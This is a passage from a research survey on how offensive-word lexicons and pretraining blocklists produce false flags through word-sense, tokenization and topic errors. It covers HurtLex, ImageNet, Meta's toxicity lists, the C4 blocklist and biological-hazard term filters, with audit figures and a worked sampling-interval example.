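Of the 1,370, Osenova marked 817 as ready, meaning clearly offensive. The other 553 were irrelevant or needed more work. Some were translation errors, such as "apple parquet", "with the exception of" and "tomahawk business", the last possibly a mistranslation of "hatchet job". Others were correct Bulgarian but not obviously insulting, including "porter", "entrepreneur", "changing clothes", "normal" and "plant biotechnologies". A few, such as "smart" and "professor", are offensive only when used ironically.

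Osenova also mentions that the entries came without senses or example sentences. The Italian experts had labelled senses, but the Bulgarian checker had to guess why each word was on the list.

*Measuring Gender Bias in West Slavic Language Models* (Martinková, Stańczak and Augenstein, 2023) reports a much simpler check of the Czech entries. A native speaker went through 3,015 entries and identified 2,231 (74%) as correct Czech words. (An appendix gives the total as 3,046.) The speaker checked only whether each word exists, so a harmless word such as the Czech for "fennel" would have passed.

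They also looked up the Polish and Slovak entries in wordnets, databases modelled on WordNet. After reducing the entries to their dictionary forms, they found 47% of the Polish ones and 36% of the Slovak ones. These figures are a poor guide to errors because wordnets leave out many real words, especially slang. The figures for a separate lexicon of about 20,000 general words were only somewhat higher, at 54% and 49%.

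Martinková and colleagues checked the list because they were using it to score language models. They gave each model sentences to complete, such as "The woman is a ...", and calculated

score = completions found in HurtLex / (number of sentences × completions per sentence).

The highest score was 0.132, meaning that 13.2% of that model's completions were on the list. A harmless word on the list raises the score whenever a model produces it. A non-word listed in place of an insult lowers the score, because completions with the real insult aren't counted. The Czech and Slovak models scored higher on sentences about men, mainly because of completions about violence, death and sickness. Words for these things are unpleasant in their ordinary senses, but calling somebody's son "sick" is often not an insult.

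### Why the audits give no sense error rate

Of the 3,114 entries, 2,377 (76%) are missing from the final Greek list. Many of these were duplicates, foreign words or broken phrases rather than sense errors, and would have been faults even if every word had one meaning.

The 1,406 words that the Greek students rejected, 45% of the original list, are a better place to look for sense errors, but a harmless word can get onto a list of insults in several ways. The program may have translated the wrong sense. An expert may have marked a sense as unpleasant that Greeks don't find offensive. Or the insult may work only in Italian. "Mozzarella" is probably an example of the last, since Italians can call a feeble person a mozzarella. The cheese would then be the correct translation of a correctly labelled sense. Stamou and colleagues don't break the 1,406 down by cause, so the share of sense errors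 could be large or small.

The audits also don't count errors caused by words that rightly stayed on the list, such as "pig", which will still match sentences about farms. The 289 Greek words that are offensive only in some contexts are especially likely to cause such errors, and the only way to measure how often they do is to check real sentences.

Bassignana and colleagues don't report how many BabelNet senses they discarded as "not offensive" before translation. That would be the most useful figure, because it would show how many unrelated senses a program collects when nobody checks them.

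Newer lists keep more of the information an auditor needs. *Explain the Flag* (2026) describes vocabularies of hate terms in English, French and Greek, drawn from the Wiktionary edition for each language. Each entry describes all the term's meanings, including harmless ones, and should explain when and why people use it offensively. A person or a language model could use these descriptions to tell the meanings apart.

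### Insults that the inventory lacks

A sense inventory is the list of meanings from which a program or person chooses the one that fits a word in a text. HurtLex had too many harmless meanings. An inventory can also lack the harmful meaning, and then even a perfect selection method will choose a harmless one.

When Osenova linked the Bulgarian list to BTB-Wordnet, a Bulgarian wordnet, the wordnet lacked either the word or the appropriate sense for 729 of the 1,370 entries. "Savage" was missing, but more often the word was there without its insulting sense. "Swine" was listed only as a farm animal, and "worm" only as an animal or a computer virus. A program limited to these senses would have to label the "swine" in "you swine" as a farm animal. The 729 probably overstates the number of missing insults, because the 1,370 entries include words like "normal" that have no insulting sense.

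English has better coverage, but gaps remain. A 2020 version of WordNet added about 3,000 synsets, some for slang and new words. Even so, *The BD-LSC Dataset* (2026), a resource for studying how slang and standard words change meaning, could not rely on WordNet or BabelNet because they lacked some slang senses of the words it covers. Its inventory combines standard senses from the *Oxford English Dictionary* with slang senses from three slang dictionaries, including Urban Dictionary.

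An inventory can also list an offensive sense without indicating that it is offensive. Nesterov, Hollink and van Ossenbruggen (2023), in *How Contentious Terms About People and Cultures are Used*, looked for such indications in WordNet, Open Dutch WordNet and two other databases. They started from 75 English and 82 Dutch terms that museum professionals had identified as contentious.

The search for contentious terms also had to deal with sense errors. For example, "primitive" is contentious in "primitive society" but not in the programming term "primitive data type". A program used averaged word vectors to compare the text of each database entry containing a term with a description of the term's contentious sense. It kept up to ten of the closest entries per term. In WordNet this produced 117 lemmas (dictionary forms of words), of which 11 were marked in some way as offensive, outdated or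 otherwise contentious. In Open Dutch WordNet, 10 of 79 lemmas were marked.

WordNet's marks are too sparse for a program to depend on, but 11 out of 117 doesn't mean that it leaves nine out of ten slurs unmarked. When Nesterov and colleagues checked 240 results from all four databases by hand, only 72% used the term in the relevant sense. If that rate holds for WordNet, about 84 of the lemmas were relevant, and the marked share rises from 9% to perhaps 13%. "Contentious" is also broader than "offensive", and the original list includes "ethnic group" and "Bombay", which no dictionary would label as slurs.

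The labels are also inconsistent. WordNet marks "Negro" as archaic and pejorative in one synset but lists it in another as an ordinary synonym of "colored". Open Dutch WordNet marks a slur for gay men in one place but not in another, and BabelNet's website displays the unmarked version among the normal Dutch words for homosexuality. The labels' format also makes them harder to use. Some are words in a definition. Others are links to a synset such as "disparagement", but WordNet uses the same type of link for plural and comparative forms.

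### ImageNet's categories of people

ImageNet is a collection of about 14 million photographs that researchers use to train image recognition systems. Its labels describe pictures instead of text, but it provides the best-documented case of people checking harm labels one synset at a time.

ImageNet, built in 2009, takes its categories from WordNet synsets. The full collection has 21,841 categories, including 2,832 under "person". For each synset, a program sent the words, in several languages, to image search engines. Paid workers, given the WordNet definition and a Wikipedia link, then selected the images that matched.

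WordNet's categories of people include slurs. The 2009 ImageNet team tried to remove these by searching the definitions for "offensive", "derogatory", "pejorative" and "slur". *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) reports that some offensive synsets got through, as one would expect, since few of the definitions are marked this way.

Yang and colleagues therefore had 12 graduate students label all 2,832 categories. A category was "offensive" if it was a slur, profanity or similar, "sensitive" if it could hurt people when misapplied, and "safe" otherwise. The students were told to mark a category unsafe if they had any doubt, and every row of the spreadsheet was set to "offensive" by default. They also had to read each definition before deciding, because the same word can have safe and unsafe senses. "Lightweight", for example, can mean a person of little significance,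 which is unsafe, or a wrestler in a lower weight class, which is safe.

Yang and colleagues marked 1,593 of ImageNet's 2,832 person categories (56%) as offensive or sensitive. Crowdworkers then rated how easily they could picture each of the remaining 1,239, because some categories, such as policyholder, can't be recognized from a photograph. Only 158 scored at least 4 out of 5, and Yang and colleagues recommended using just those to train image recognition.

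That amounts to dropping 2,674 categories, but ImageNet (2021) announced the removal of 2,702. Luccioni and Crawford (2024), in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, counted 19,167 categories in the new version, which is consistent with 2,674 removals. The smaller and much more popular version of ImageNet, with 1,000 categories, did not change. It has three categories of people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player.

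Like the Greek figures, the 56% is not a sense error rate. The unsafe categories include "orphan", "separatist" and "Zen Buddhist", all of which WordNet defines correctly. The objection is to putting these labels on photographs of strangers. Luccioni and Crawford also criticise the standard because the paper never defines safety or specifies for whom the images should be safe.

### Labels by synset, pictures by word

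Because the students labelled synsets, they could remove the insulting sense of "lightweight" and keep the sense that means a wrestler. With a list of words, they would have had to keep or remove both senses.

Many ImageNet categories share words, so synsets are needed to tell them apart. *On zero-shot recognition of generic objects* (2019) reports that half of the words used as ImageNet labels also name another WordNet concept, and that 38% of the categories share a word with another ImageNet category. For example, "cairn" is both a heap of stones and a breed of terrier.

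The animal categories provide a small test of how well the separation worked. *Bugs in the Data* (2022) examined the wildlife photographs in the 1,000-category version and found that 12.3% were mislabeled. In the category for the bird called a crane, 22% were mislabeled. Those pictures showed herons and egrets, not construction machinery. The label had the right sense, but the workers had trouble telling these similar birds from cranes.

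Other categories did less well because the image searches used words, not synsets. WordNet has a noun "ancient" for a person who lived in ancient times. Searches for it returned ancient objects, and Yang and colleagues found that workers sometimes approved these without reading the definition properly. A classifier trained on the photographs recognised the category with 89% accuracy, because old artefacts look nothing like the people in the other categories. A high score on a dataset's own labels is therefore weak evidence that the labels have their intended meaning.

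WordNet distinguishes "sunglass", a lens for starting fires with sunlight, from "sunglasses". *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) reports that the first definition got lost while the team was building the dataset. ImageNet still has a category for each word, but both represent eyewear because people merged the two senses when they chose the pictures.

Synsets can also draw distinctions that are too fine, which adds work without improving safety. WordNet has separate synsets for a "bridegroom" who has recently married and one who is taking part in his own wedding. The classifier identified the first correctly only 40% of the time, largely because it confused the two. Luccioni and Crawford found two categories each for "captain" and "runner" in the cleaned version.

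Deleting a category did not always delete its images, because many had more than one label. Luccioni and Crawford found 25,593 images from the removed categories still in the collection under other labels. Some images from "cover girl" remained under "G-string", and some from "lover" remained under "bosom".

Model developers have also been slow to adopt the correction. Luccioni and Crawford looked at 65 published models trained on versions of the full ImageNet. Of the 20 that dated from after the cleaned version's release, only one used it. Of all 65, 24 used the 2011 version, which ImageNet's website no longer offers, and 38 used copies kept by Google and Microsoft. Those copies predate the cleaning, so they still have the categories that the 12 students marked as unsafe.

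## How often a listed word is harmless in context

The HurtLex auditors judged words in isolation. Researchers at Meta instead ran their own lists of offensive words over text and read the flagged sentences. None of the flagged sentences in Spanish were harmless, compared with 59% of those in Simplified Chinese.

### How a match becomes a label

A matching program splits the text into words, a step called tokenization. It then compares each word, or short run of words, with the list. If anything matches, the whole sentence gets the label.

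Offensive words often appear inside harmless ones, so a program that searches for them has to match only whole words. Otherwise, a search for "ass" would flag "bass" and "assistant". *No Language Left Behind* (2022) describes Meta's translation system for 200 languages and its accompanying word lists. Its program counts an entry only if there is a space, or the start or end of the line, on each side.

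That rule fails in languages like Chinese and Burmese, which don't put spaces between words. For these, Meta used software that cuts text into frequently occurring pieces. A cut in the wrong place can produce a listed word, much as splitting "therapist" after "the" produces "rapist". This is a tokenization error rather than a sense error, because the writer never used the word.

Many programs simplify words before checking them against a list. Meta's program converts everything to lower case, which removes the difference between some names and ordinary nouns. In *Added Toxicity Mitigation at Inference Time for Multimodal and Massively Multilingual Translation* (2023), the capitalised "Pet" matched an entry on the Catalan list because *pet* is a noun that can be vulgar. Something similar probably happened in *Investigating Annotator Bias in Large Language Models for Hate Speech Detection*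 (2024), where a keyword search for offensive tweets returned one about the basketball player Keith Bogans. "Bogan" is Australian slang for an uncouth person. Other programs reduce each word to its dictionary form. The one in *Explain the Flag* does this in Greek, where one word can mean "sister", "nun" or a slur for a gay man.

A rule that labels a text after a single match mislabels harmless texts more often as they get longer. If 1% of harmless sentences contain a listed word, and those sentences are scattered at random, about 40% of harmless 50-sentence articles will contain at least one.

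### Native speakers check Meta's lists

Professional translators made Meta's lists by hand, starting from an English list to which they could add terms. For each word, a template gave them the part of speech and pointed to a dictionary definition of the offensive sense. It also included advice to replace ambiguous words with short phrases. Half of the lists have 143 entries or fewer.

The results below therefore measure the matching step and are not direct evidence about automatically built taxonomies. A list copied from a taxonomy would lack these precautions and probably do worse.

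Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale*, tested the lists on machine translations of HolisticBias, a set of 472,991 English sentences, such as "I am a disabled parent," that a program generated from templates. A model translated the sentences into 164 languages, and the researchers searched the translations for listed words. The English list had flagged none of the original sentences, so any listed words in the translations would mostly be translation errors.

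For eight of the languages, a native-speaking linguist read every flagged sentence and decided whether the listed word was offensive in that sentence. The instructions gave "You should feel nothing but a small prick" as an example of a harmless use. Words that are offensive in every context counted as correct matches.

| Language | Flagged sentences | Harmless | False-flag share |
|---|---|---|---|
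| Simplified Chinese | 49 | 29 | 59.2% |
| Western Persian | 1,192 | 427 | 35.8% |
| Kinyarwanda | 5,264 | 313 | 5.9% |
| Basque | 4,802 | 45 | 0.9% |
| French | 898 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Spanish | 1,827 | 0 | 0% |
| Catalan | 158 | 0 | 0% |
| Traditional Chinese | 0 | 0 | none flagged |

Costa-jussà and colleagues call the last column the false positive rate and write that it is below 1% in five languages. One of the five must be Traditional Chinese, which had no flagged sentences, so the evidence covers only four. The column actually gives the share of flagged sentences that were harmless. The false positive rate is the share of harmless translations that were flagged, which for Western Persian is about 0.09% (427 of roughly 472,000).

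These false flags are closer to pure sense errors than most in the literature, because the linguists looked for listed words with a harmless meaning and didn't count quoted swearwords as false flags. But the lists also include some words for body parts, and a medical use of one would be harmless without any change of sense.

The eight lists are also better than some of the others. The researchers had already dropped 27 languages because their program couldn't separate the words reliably, and two more, Igbo and Pangasinan, because so many entries were offensive only in some contexts.

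### The same lists on ordinary sentences

The lists did much worse on FLORES-200, a set of formal sentences for testing translation systems. They flagged only 37 translations across the same eight languages, and 32 of those (86%) were harmless. All nine flags in Western Persian were false, as were 19 of the 23 in Kinyarwanda. French and Spanish had no flags.

*SeamlessM4T* (2023), on a later Meta system that translates speech, reports much the same contrast. When FLEURS, a collection of recorded sentences, was translated from English, 80–84% of the detections were false, compared with only 2–3% on HolisticBias. The paper gives two main causes, tokenization problems and listed words that are offensive only in some contexts, but doesn't give the number of errors from each, so the 80–84% is not a rate of word sense errors alone.

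The share of detections that are false depends on the text, as the FLEURS translations into English show. In SeamlessM4T's output, 57.7% of detections were false, against 19.7% for an older system that translated the same recordings. For every 200 detections in the older system's output, SeamlessM4T's had about 100. False detections rose from about 39 to 58, while correct ones fell from about 161 to 42. The word list looks less accurate with SeamlessM4T mainly because SeamlessM4T made fewer offensive mistakes.

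In *Added Toxicity Mitigation at Inference Time for Multimodal and Massively Multilingual Translation*, a native speaker checked toxicity detections in Spanish translations and found 826 correct and 30 false, a false-flag share of 3.5%. After the researchers applied a method that suppresses offensive output, 59 correct and 4 false detections remained, and the share rose to 6.3%. The false ones included "vegas", "homo" and "perico" (a parakeet), which the researchers thought should never count as offensive.

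### Tweets found with a hate lexicon

The best-known figure for a hate lexicon comes from Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*. They searched Twitter for words on a list from Hatebase, a website that collects words its users consider hate speech. They then downloaded 85.4 million tweets from 33,458 people who had used the words, and randomly sampled about 25,000 that contained a listed term. At least three paid workers labelled each sampled tweet, and were told to consider the context as well as the words.

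| Label | Majority chose it | All chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 5% | 1.3% |
| Offensive but not hate speech | 76% | 53% |
| Neither | 16.6% | 11.8% |

About 95% of these labels are wrong if a match means "hate speech", but only about 17% are wrong if it means "offensive". Both figures come from the workers' readings of the same tweets, so a false-flag share means little unless the exact label is known.

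Sense errors are probably concentrated in the "neither" group. Davidson and colleagues mention tweets that were in the sample only because they contained "charlie" or "bird", words on the Hatebase list that people rarely use hatefully. But the group also includes a tweet praising an openly gay actor, which uses "gay" in its usual sense without insulting anyone. The 17% figure isn't a strict upper limit either, because the workers labelled whole tweets. If someone swore about a noisy bird, the tweet would count as offensive even though the listed word was harmless.

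Later papers don't always report these numbers correctly. *HALTT* (Franzese, Benamara and colleagues, 2026) cites the study as evidence of false positive rates as high as 76%, but 76% is the share of matching tweets that workers judged offensive but not hate speech.

### Separating word senses from other harmless uses

Kurrek, Saleem and Ruths (2022), in *Enriching Abusive Language Detection with Community Context*, use one of the few collections that count sense errors separately. It has 39,811 Reddit comments, each containing a slur, which human annotators sorted into four groups:

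| Use of the slur | Comments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Derogatory | 20,531 | 51.6% |
| Neither derogatory nor reclaimed | 16,729 | 42.0% |
| A different word with the same spelling | 1,998 | 5.0% |
| Reclaimed by the group it targets | 553 | 1.4% |

Nearly half of the comments were not derogatory, but only about one in ten of those used the listed word in another sense. One such comment came from a forum about Honda cars, where a slur for transgender people is short for "transmission". Perfect disambiguation would therefore have removed about 10% of the false flags in this collection.

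That 10% is specific to slurs, most of which have few other meanings. The false flags for a word with many meanings, such as "shot", would include far more sense errors. The researchers also chose the comments from hostile, supportive and general forums to make sure the targeted groups were well represented, so the collection isn't a random sample of Reddit.

Two recent studies help describe the other 90%. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) sorts uses of slurs into types that include quoting a slur, discussing the word, recalling a time somebody used it, and being sarcastic. In most of these types, the slur keeps its offensive sense. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) tested AutoMod, the chat filter of the streaming site Twitch. On the dataset where AutoMod made most of its false flags, nearly 73% of the wrongly flagged messages contained profanity. A friendly message containing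 a swearword is harmless, even though the swearword keeps its usual meaning.

### Newer lexicons

Recent work offers more evidence on how many listed words are ambiguous than on how often the matches are wrong. Franzese and colleagues merged nine lexicons, including HurtLex and Hatebase, and looked up the entries in Wiktionary. Of the 6,696 words left after cleaning, 2,503 had at least one sense marked as derogatory or offensive and at least one neutral sense, and met limits on frequency and number of definitions. By Wiktionary's labels, at least 37% of the words have a harmless sense.

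The researchers then used a small language model to classify whether each of those 2,503 words had both an offensive and an inoffensive meaning, giving it the definitions but not the words themselves. The model labeled 2,427 words as having both when the prompt included examples and quotations, but only 522 when it didn't. The 37% figure is therefore fairly uncertain, because it depends on what counts as a neutral meaning.

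Coded language is an extreme case, because people choose the words for their innocent meanings. "Soy" usually refers to the bean, but some people use it to mock liberal men as effeminate. In *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024) searched Reddit and the records of the US Congress for more than 1,000 forms of such terms and found about 7.1 million matches. They note that matching alone can't separate coded uses from innocent ones. They kept only examples they were highly confident about, so their final dataset of 16,550 coded examples doesn't show what share of the matches were harmful.

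*Explain the Flag* has a language model check every match and reports accuracy only after that check. There seem to be no recent figures for raw matches comparable to Meta's.

### Why the rates differ so much

Part of the difference between collections comes from how common offensive text is. Meta's English list gives enough numbers to show this. *No Language Left Behind* tested it on public comments that people had already labelled, 13.8% of them toxic. The list caught 71.4% of the toxic comments and flagged 6.6% of the harmless ones, so about 37% of its flags were false. With the same two rates, the formula for the false-flag share gives these results:

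| Toxic share of the text | False-flag share |
|---|---|
| 50% | 8% |
| 13.8% | 37% |
| 1% | 90% |

The last row is close to the results for FLORES-200 and FLEURS, where offensive translations are rare. Offensive translations were also rare in HolisticBias, where the lists flagged under 1% of the translations in all but 13 of the 164 languages. But in most of the languages checked, few of those flags were false.

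The calculation assumes that harmless text contains listed words at the same rate everywhere, but HolisticBias doesn't fit that assumption. Its sentences come from only 26 templates, so harmless translations probably rarely contain an ambiguous word. Even in Western Persian, the list flagged only about 0.09% of the harmless translations, compared with 6.6% of the harmless English comments.

A developer can reduce false flags by flagging a comment only if it contains two different listed words. In the same test, this cut the false-flag share from 37% to 12%, but the list then caught only 20% of the toxic comments.

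The differences between languages are harder to explain. Chinese has the tokenization problem, but Persian and French both put spaces between words, and their shares were 35.8% and 0.1%. One possible reason is that a few common words can largely determine a list's share. In a hypothetical list of 100 words, 99 are always offensive and match 10 sentences each. The other is "shot", which matches 1,000 sentences and is harmless in 950 of them. That one word makes 48% of the list's 1,990 flags false.

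HolisticBias makes this effect stronger because each descriptor, such as "disabled", appears in about 780 sentences on average. If the model mistranslates one descriptor, the same error can appear hundreds of times. For example, offensive translations of "queer" account for 218 of the 897 correct flags in French. The 427 false flags in Persian could also come from a few entries, though Costa-jussà and colleagues don't list them.

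### A thousand sentences with "shot"

Suppose a developer puts "shot" on a weapons list because it can mean ammunition. A program then searches a large collection of text and labels every sentence containing "shot" as "weapons". The developer reads 1,000 of these sentences and sorts them by meaning. The counts are invented, and for simplicity none of the sentences is about gunfire or a wound.

| Meaning of "shot" | Sentences |
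|---|---|
| Injection | 310 |
| Stroke or attempt at goal in sport | 280 |
| Photograph or piece of film | 170 |
| Attempt or guess | 100 |
| Small drink | 90 |
| Ammunition | 50 |

The label is wrong for 950 of the 1,000 sentences, or 95%, and all 950 are sense errors. The error rate is higher if "weapons" is supposed to mark dangerous content and not just a topic, because some of the other 50 sentences will be about things like lead shot from a shipwreck.

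The developer could follow the advice in Meta's template and replace "shot" with phrases such as "lead shot". If 30 of the 50 ammunition sentences contained one of these phrases and none of the 950 other sentences did, the change would remove all 950 wrong matches and 20 of the 50 correct ones.

### How many sentences to read

Nobody needs to read 1,000 sentences to discover that "shot" is a bad entry. A small random sample gives an estimate, and a confidence interval shows how far off it might be. If *x* of the *n* sentences in the sample are harmless, the 95% interval for the harmless share is approximately

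(*x* + 1.92) / (*n* + 3.84) ± [1.96 / (*n* + 3.84)] × √(*x*(*n* − *x*)/*n* + 0.96).

This is the Wilson interval. Over many samples, about 95% of such intervals contain the true share. It works better than the usual textbook formula when the share is close to 0% or 100%, as it often is for listed words. With 95% of the sample harmless, it gives:

| Sentences read | Harmless | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
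| 20 | 19 | 76% to 99% |
| 100 | 95 | 89% to 98% |
| 400 | 380 | 92% to 97% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 93% to 96% |

Twenty sentences are enough to reject "shot", because even at the low end of the interval, three in four matches are wrong. Halving the width of the interval would require reading roughly four times as many sentences.

It takes far more work to show that a word is safe to keep. If all 20 sampled sentences with "rifle" are about weapons, up to 16% of the word's matches could still be harmless. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 380 sentences with no harmless ones.

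Meta's figure of 100% for Basque on FLORES-200 is based on two sentences, and the same formula gives an interval of 34% to 100%. For all 37 flagged sentences together, the interval is 72% to 94%. Both intervals are too narrow if the same few words caused most of the flags, because the formula treats each sentence as independent evidence.

For that reason, an auditor should remove near-duplicates and take at most one sentence from each document. The sample should also come from the text that the list will label. "Shot" usually refers to shooting on a hunting forum and to an injection in a clinic's messages, so an estimate from one is of little use for the other.

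Meta's lists average 271 entries. An auditor who read 20 sentences for each entry would read 5,420 sentences per list, which would take about 15 hours at ten seconds each. An auditor with less time can start with the words that match most often, because those produce most of the labels.

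## Term lists that filter pretraining data

A language model gains most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it is trained to predict the next word in hundreds of billions of words of text, mostly from the web. Before pretraining, many developers remove documents they consider harmful. Some use a blocklist, deleting any document that contains a listed word.

When a filter matches "shot" in an article about flu, it removes the whole article, including the paragraphs that don't mention shots. This leaves the model with less text about vaccination to learn from, but doesn't teach it to connect vaccination with weapons, as a mislabelled article might.

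### The C4 blocklist

C4 is a collection of English web pages that Google built to train its T5 model. Google excluded every page that contained any word from a list of "bad" words, which was originally compiled to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions.

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues sampled 100,000 pages dropped by a term list and used a program to sort them into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others were about science, medicine, law or politics. The other 69% of pages could still include harmful ones, since a page about politics can be full of slurs. In a smaller sample that the researchers read, 22% of the dropped pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were not offensive or not sexual.

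Some of the removed pages discussed laws on same-sex marriage. "Sex" is on the list because of the sexual act, but in "same-sex" it means being male or female. If "sex" was the word that matched, removing those pages was a sense error. A page of medical advice about sex is also harmless, but it uses the word in the listed sense, so removing it isn't a sense error. The audit doesn't give counts for the two cases.

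The list removed 42% of the documents that a program classified as African American English and 32% of those it classified as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those it classified as white-aligned English. Dodge and colleagues recommended against using any blocklist on web text.

### Who still uses word lists

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveys 55 technical reports on language models. It lists only three models, T5, Falcon and Gemma, under "rule-based" filtering, which covers word lists and other handwritten rules. Gemma's report mentions only "heuristics", so its filter may not have used a word list. Ten other models in the survey's table have no description of harm filtering, so developers may use word lists more often than they document them.

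Reports from 2026 are no clearer about filtering methods. *From Data to Device* (2026), on a German language model for phones, describes using rules and word lists to remove profane text. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) mentions automated filtering of sexual content but doesn't describe the method.

Stranisci and Hardmeier also ran seven filters on web text that mentioned people listed in Wikidata, a public database. They compared how much of this text the filters removed for people of different genders and origins. Their "postcolonial" origin category includes ethnic minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

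| Filter | Western men | Postcolonial men | Western women | Postcolonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective classifier | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| FastText classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
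| Similarity to pages popular on Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

With every word list and classifier, one of the two groups of women lost the most text. The similarity filters, which are meant to select for quality, removed far more text overall and more from men than from women, but they kept most of the sentences that the other filters flagged as harmful.

Sense errors probably don't explain the gap between men and women. The harm filters removed "pornographic actor" more often than any other occupation among Western women, so many of the removed sentences really were about pornography. But the most frequent matches include words with harmless senses. "Dick" is among the top five for the C4 list, and because the sample is built around named people, many of those matches could be men called Dick. The top five for the Hatebase list include "dykes", which can also mean sea walls,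 and "married to", which doesn't seem harmful in any sense. The study doesn't count how many matches use each sense.

In a follow-up study, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) asked two linguistics students which of 500 sentences they would remove. The students would have kept 88.5% of the content flagged by the C4 list, a Hatebase list or either of two classifiers. The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which automated systems disagreed, so this figure isn't an error rate for ordinary web text. The students also weighed the harm of losing a sentence against the harm of keeping it, so they could keep one that was offensive.

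### A blocklist of biological terms

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a much more careful list to keep a model from learning facts useful for biological weapons. They started from two existing collections of papers, one on hazardous topics and one on general biology.

The researchers gave 15,231 of the hazard-related papers to Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, and prompted it to extract scientific terms that rarely occur elsewhere. The prompt excluded common English words and words that the pandemic had made common, such as "coronavirus". Llama then classified each term, on its own, as relevant or irrelevant to biological risk. They also required hazard-related papers to account for at least 40% of a term's occurrences in the two collections. This left 6,178 terms.

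Most of the 100 terms in the published random sample are names with a single meaning, such as "phlebovirus" and "canarypox virus". A few could appear in unrelated text. For example, "replication capacity" might describe a database. A list like this should cause far fewer sense errors than one containing "shot" or "sex".

However, the procedure had no reliable way to detect a term's everyday meaning. Llama judged the terms without context, and the 40% rule counted occurrences only in biology papers. "Shot" means an injection in nearly all such papers, so the rule would not detect that the word is also used in basketball.

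In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used a handmade blocklist to remove text about AI, to test whether reading about badly behaved AI makes a model behave badly. A single use of "transformer", a type of neural network, was enough to remove a document, and the word was among the most frequent triggers. It would also match pages about power stations and toy robots. Another entry, "MIRI", is the name of both an AI safety organisation and an instrument on the James Webb Space Telescope. Because the search ignored capital letters, it would also match Miri, a city in Malaysia.

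Tice and colleagues designed their term list to catch all 230 relevant test documents because, for their experiment, missing a relevant document was worse than losing an irrelevant one. The list removed 9.3% of the pretraining data. They did not measure its precision, and they say the approach is probably unsuitable for production models.

### How many of the flags were false

O'Brien and colleagues flagged a document if it contained at least two of their terms. They tested this on two sets of documents. The first contained research papers and versions of them that a language model had rewritten as articles, lectures or exams. The second also included web pages.

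| Test documents | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Papers and rewritten papers | 58.28% | 98.02% |
| The same, plus web pages | 44.02% | 98.21% |

The sizes of the sets imply that the list flagged roughly half of the harmless documents in the first set. Its precision was still 58% because 43% of the documents in that set were hazard-related, a far higher share than on the web.

In another part of the study, which gives a better idea of the web, the researchers had Llama label web pages that the blocklist had already flagged. Their counts add up to 8,538 hazard-related pages out of 74,865, or 11%. By Llama's labels, about 89% of the flags were false, even though the researchers had instructed it to treat borderline pages as hazardous.

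The recall figures are much weaker evidence of how well the list works on web pages. The list had already flagged every web page in the second test set, so none could count as a miss. The list might overlook a dangerous page written in plain language, and this test would not show it.

Used alone, the list removed 8.42% of the documents (about 35 million) in the main phase of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final phase with more scientific text. If the 89% figure is typical, roughly 30 million of the 35 million were harmless.

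### Errors of sense and errors of topic

Few of those 30 million are likely to be sense errors. When a general biology paper mentions a canarypox virus, the term does refer to the virus, and the paper is harmless because of what it says about the virus.

The examples that O'Brien and colleagues print are mostly of this type. One is a news report on oil prices during the Omicron wave of COVID-19, and another is a Wikipedia article on a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short. Both refer to the disease in its ordinary sense. The prompt excluded "coronavirus", but the plural "coronaviruses" appears in the printed sample of terms, which may partly explain why COVID-19 caused so many false flags.

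Two other examples are harder to explain. One is a programmer's question about protecting code written for Microsoft's .NET platform, and the other is a set of sentences for translation into French, including one about drought monitoring. The first could be a sense error, since abbreviations are a likely source of these and "NET" is also short for "neutrophil extracellular trap", a structure that white blood cells release. But the study doesn't identify which terms matched or report whether "NET" was on the list. It also doesn't divide the false flags by cause, so the share due to word senses is unknown.

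### Adding a classifier that uses context

The filter removed these examples even after a second check. In the two-stage version, the blocklist only selects which documents go to ModernBERT, a small language model that the researchers trained to recognise hazard-related text. The model processes whole passages, so it can distinguish a paper on making a virus more infectious from a report on oil prices.

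How many documents the classifier restores depends on the cutoff. O'Brien and colleagues removed a document if the classifier scored any part of it above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the final phase, this reduced removals from 9.36% of documents to 4.96%. With a cutoff of 0.5, removals would have fallen to 2.02% in the final phase, and from 8.42% to 0.94% in the main phase. They trained a model with the higher cutoff but left it out of their main tests.

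They tested all four combinations of the list alone and the two-stage filter. Hazard knowledge below is the average score on two tests where guessing scores 25%. General knowledge is the average score on four standard tests.

| Main phase | Final phase | Hazard knowledge | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | No filter | 39.7% | 56.1% |
| List | List | 29.9% | 55.5% |
| List | List and classifier | 30.4% | 57.9% |
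| List and classifier | List and classifier | 30.5% | 57.4% |
| List and classifier | List | 31.0% | 56.2% |

Using the classifier in both phases raised hazard knowledge by 0.6 points and general knowledge by 1.8, compared with the list alone. The trade is less favorable than it looks, because most of the 1.8 points comes from one test, LAMBADA, in which the model supplies the last word of a passage. On MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects, the gain was only 0.7 points.

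Filtering is most likely to damage a model's knowledge of harmless biology. The researchers set aside the high-school and college biology questions in MMLU to measure this, but their results tables give only one score for the whole exam. That score fell from 44.9% to 43.2% when the list alone was used in both phases. It could hide a much larger fall in biology, because the biology questions cover only two of the exam's 57 subjects.

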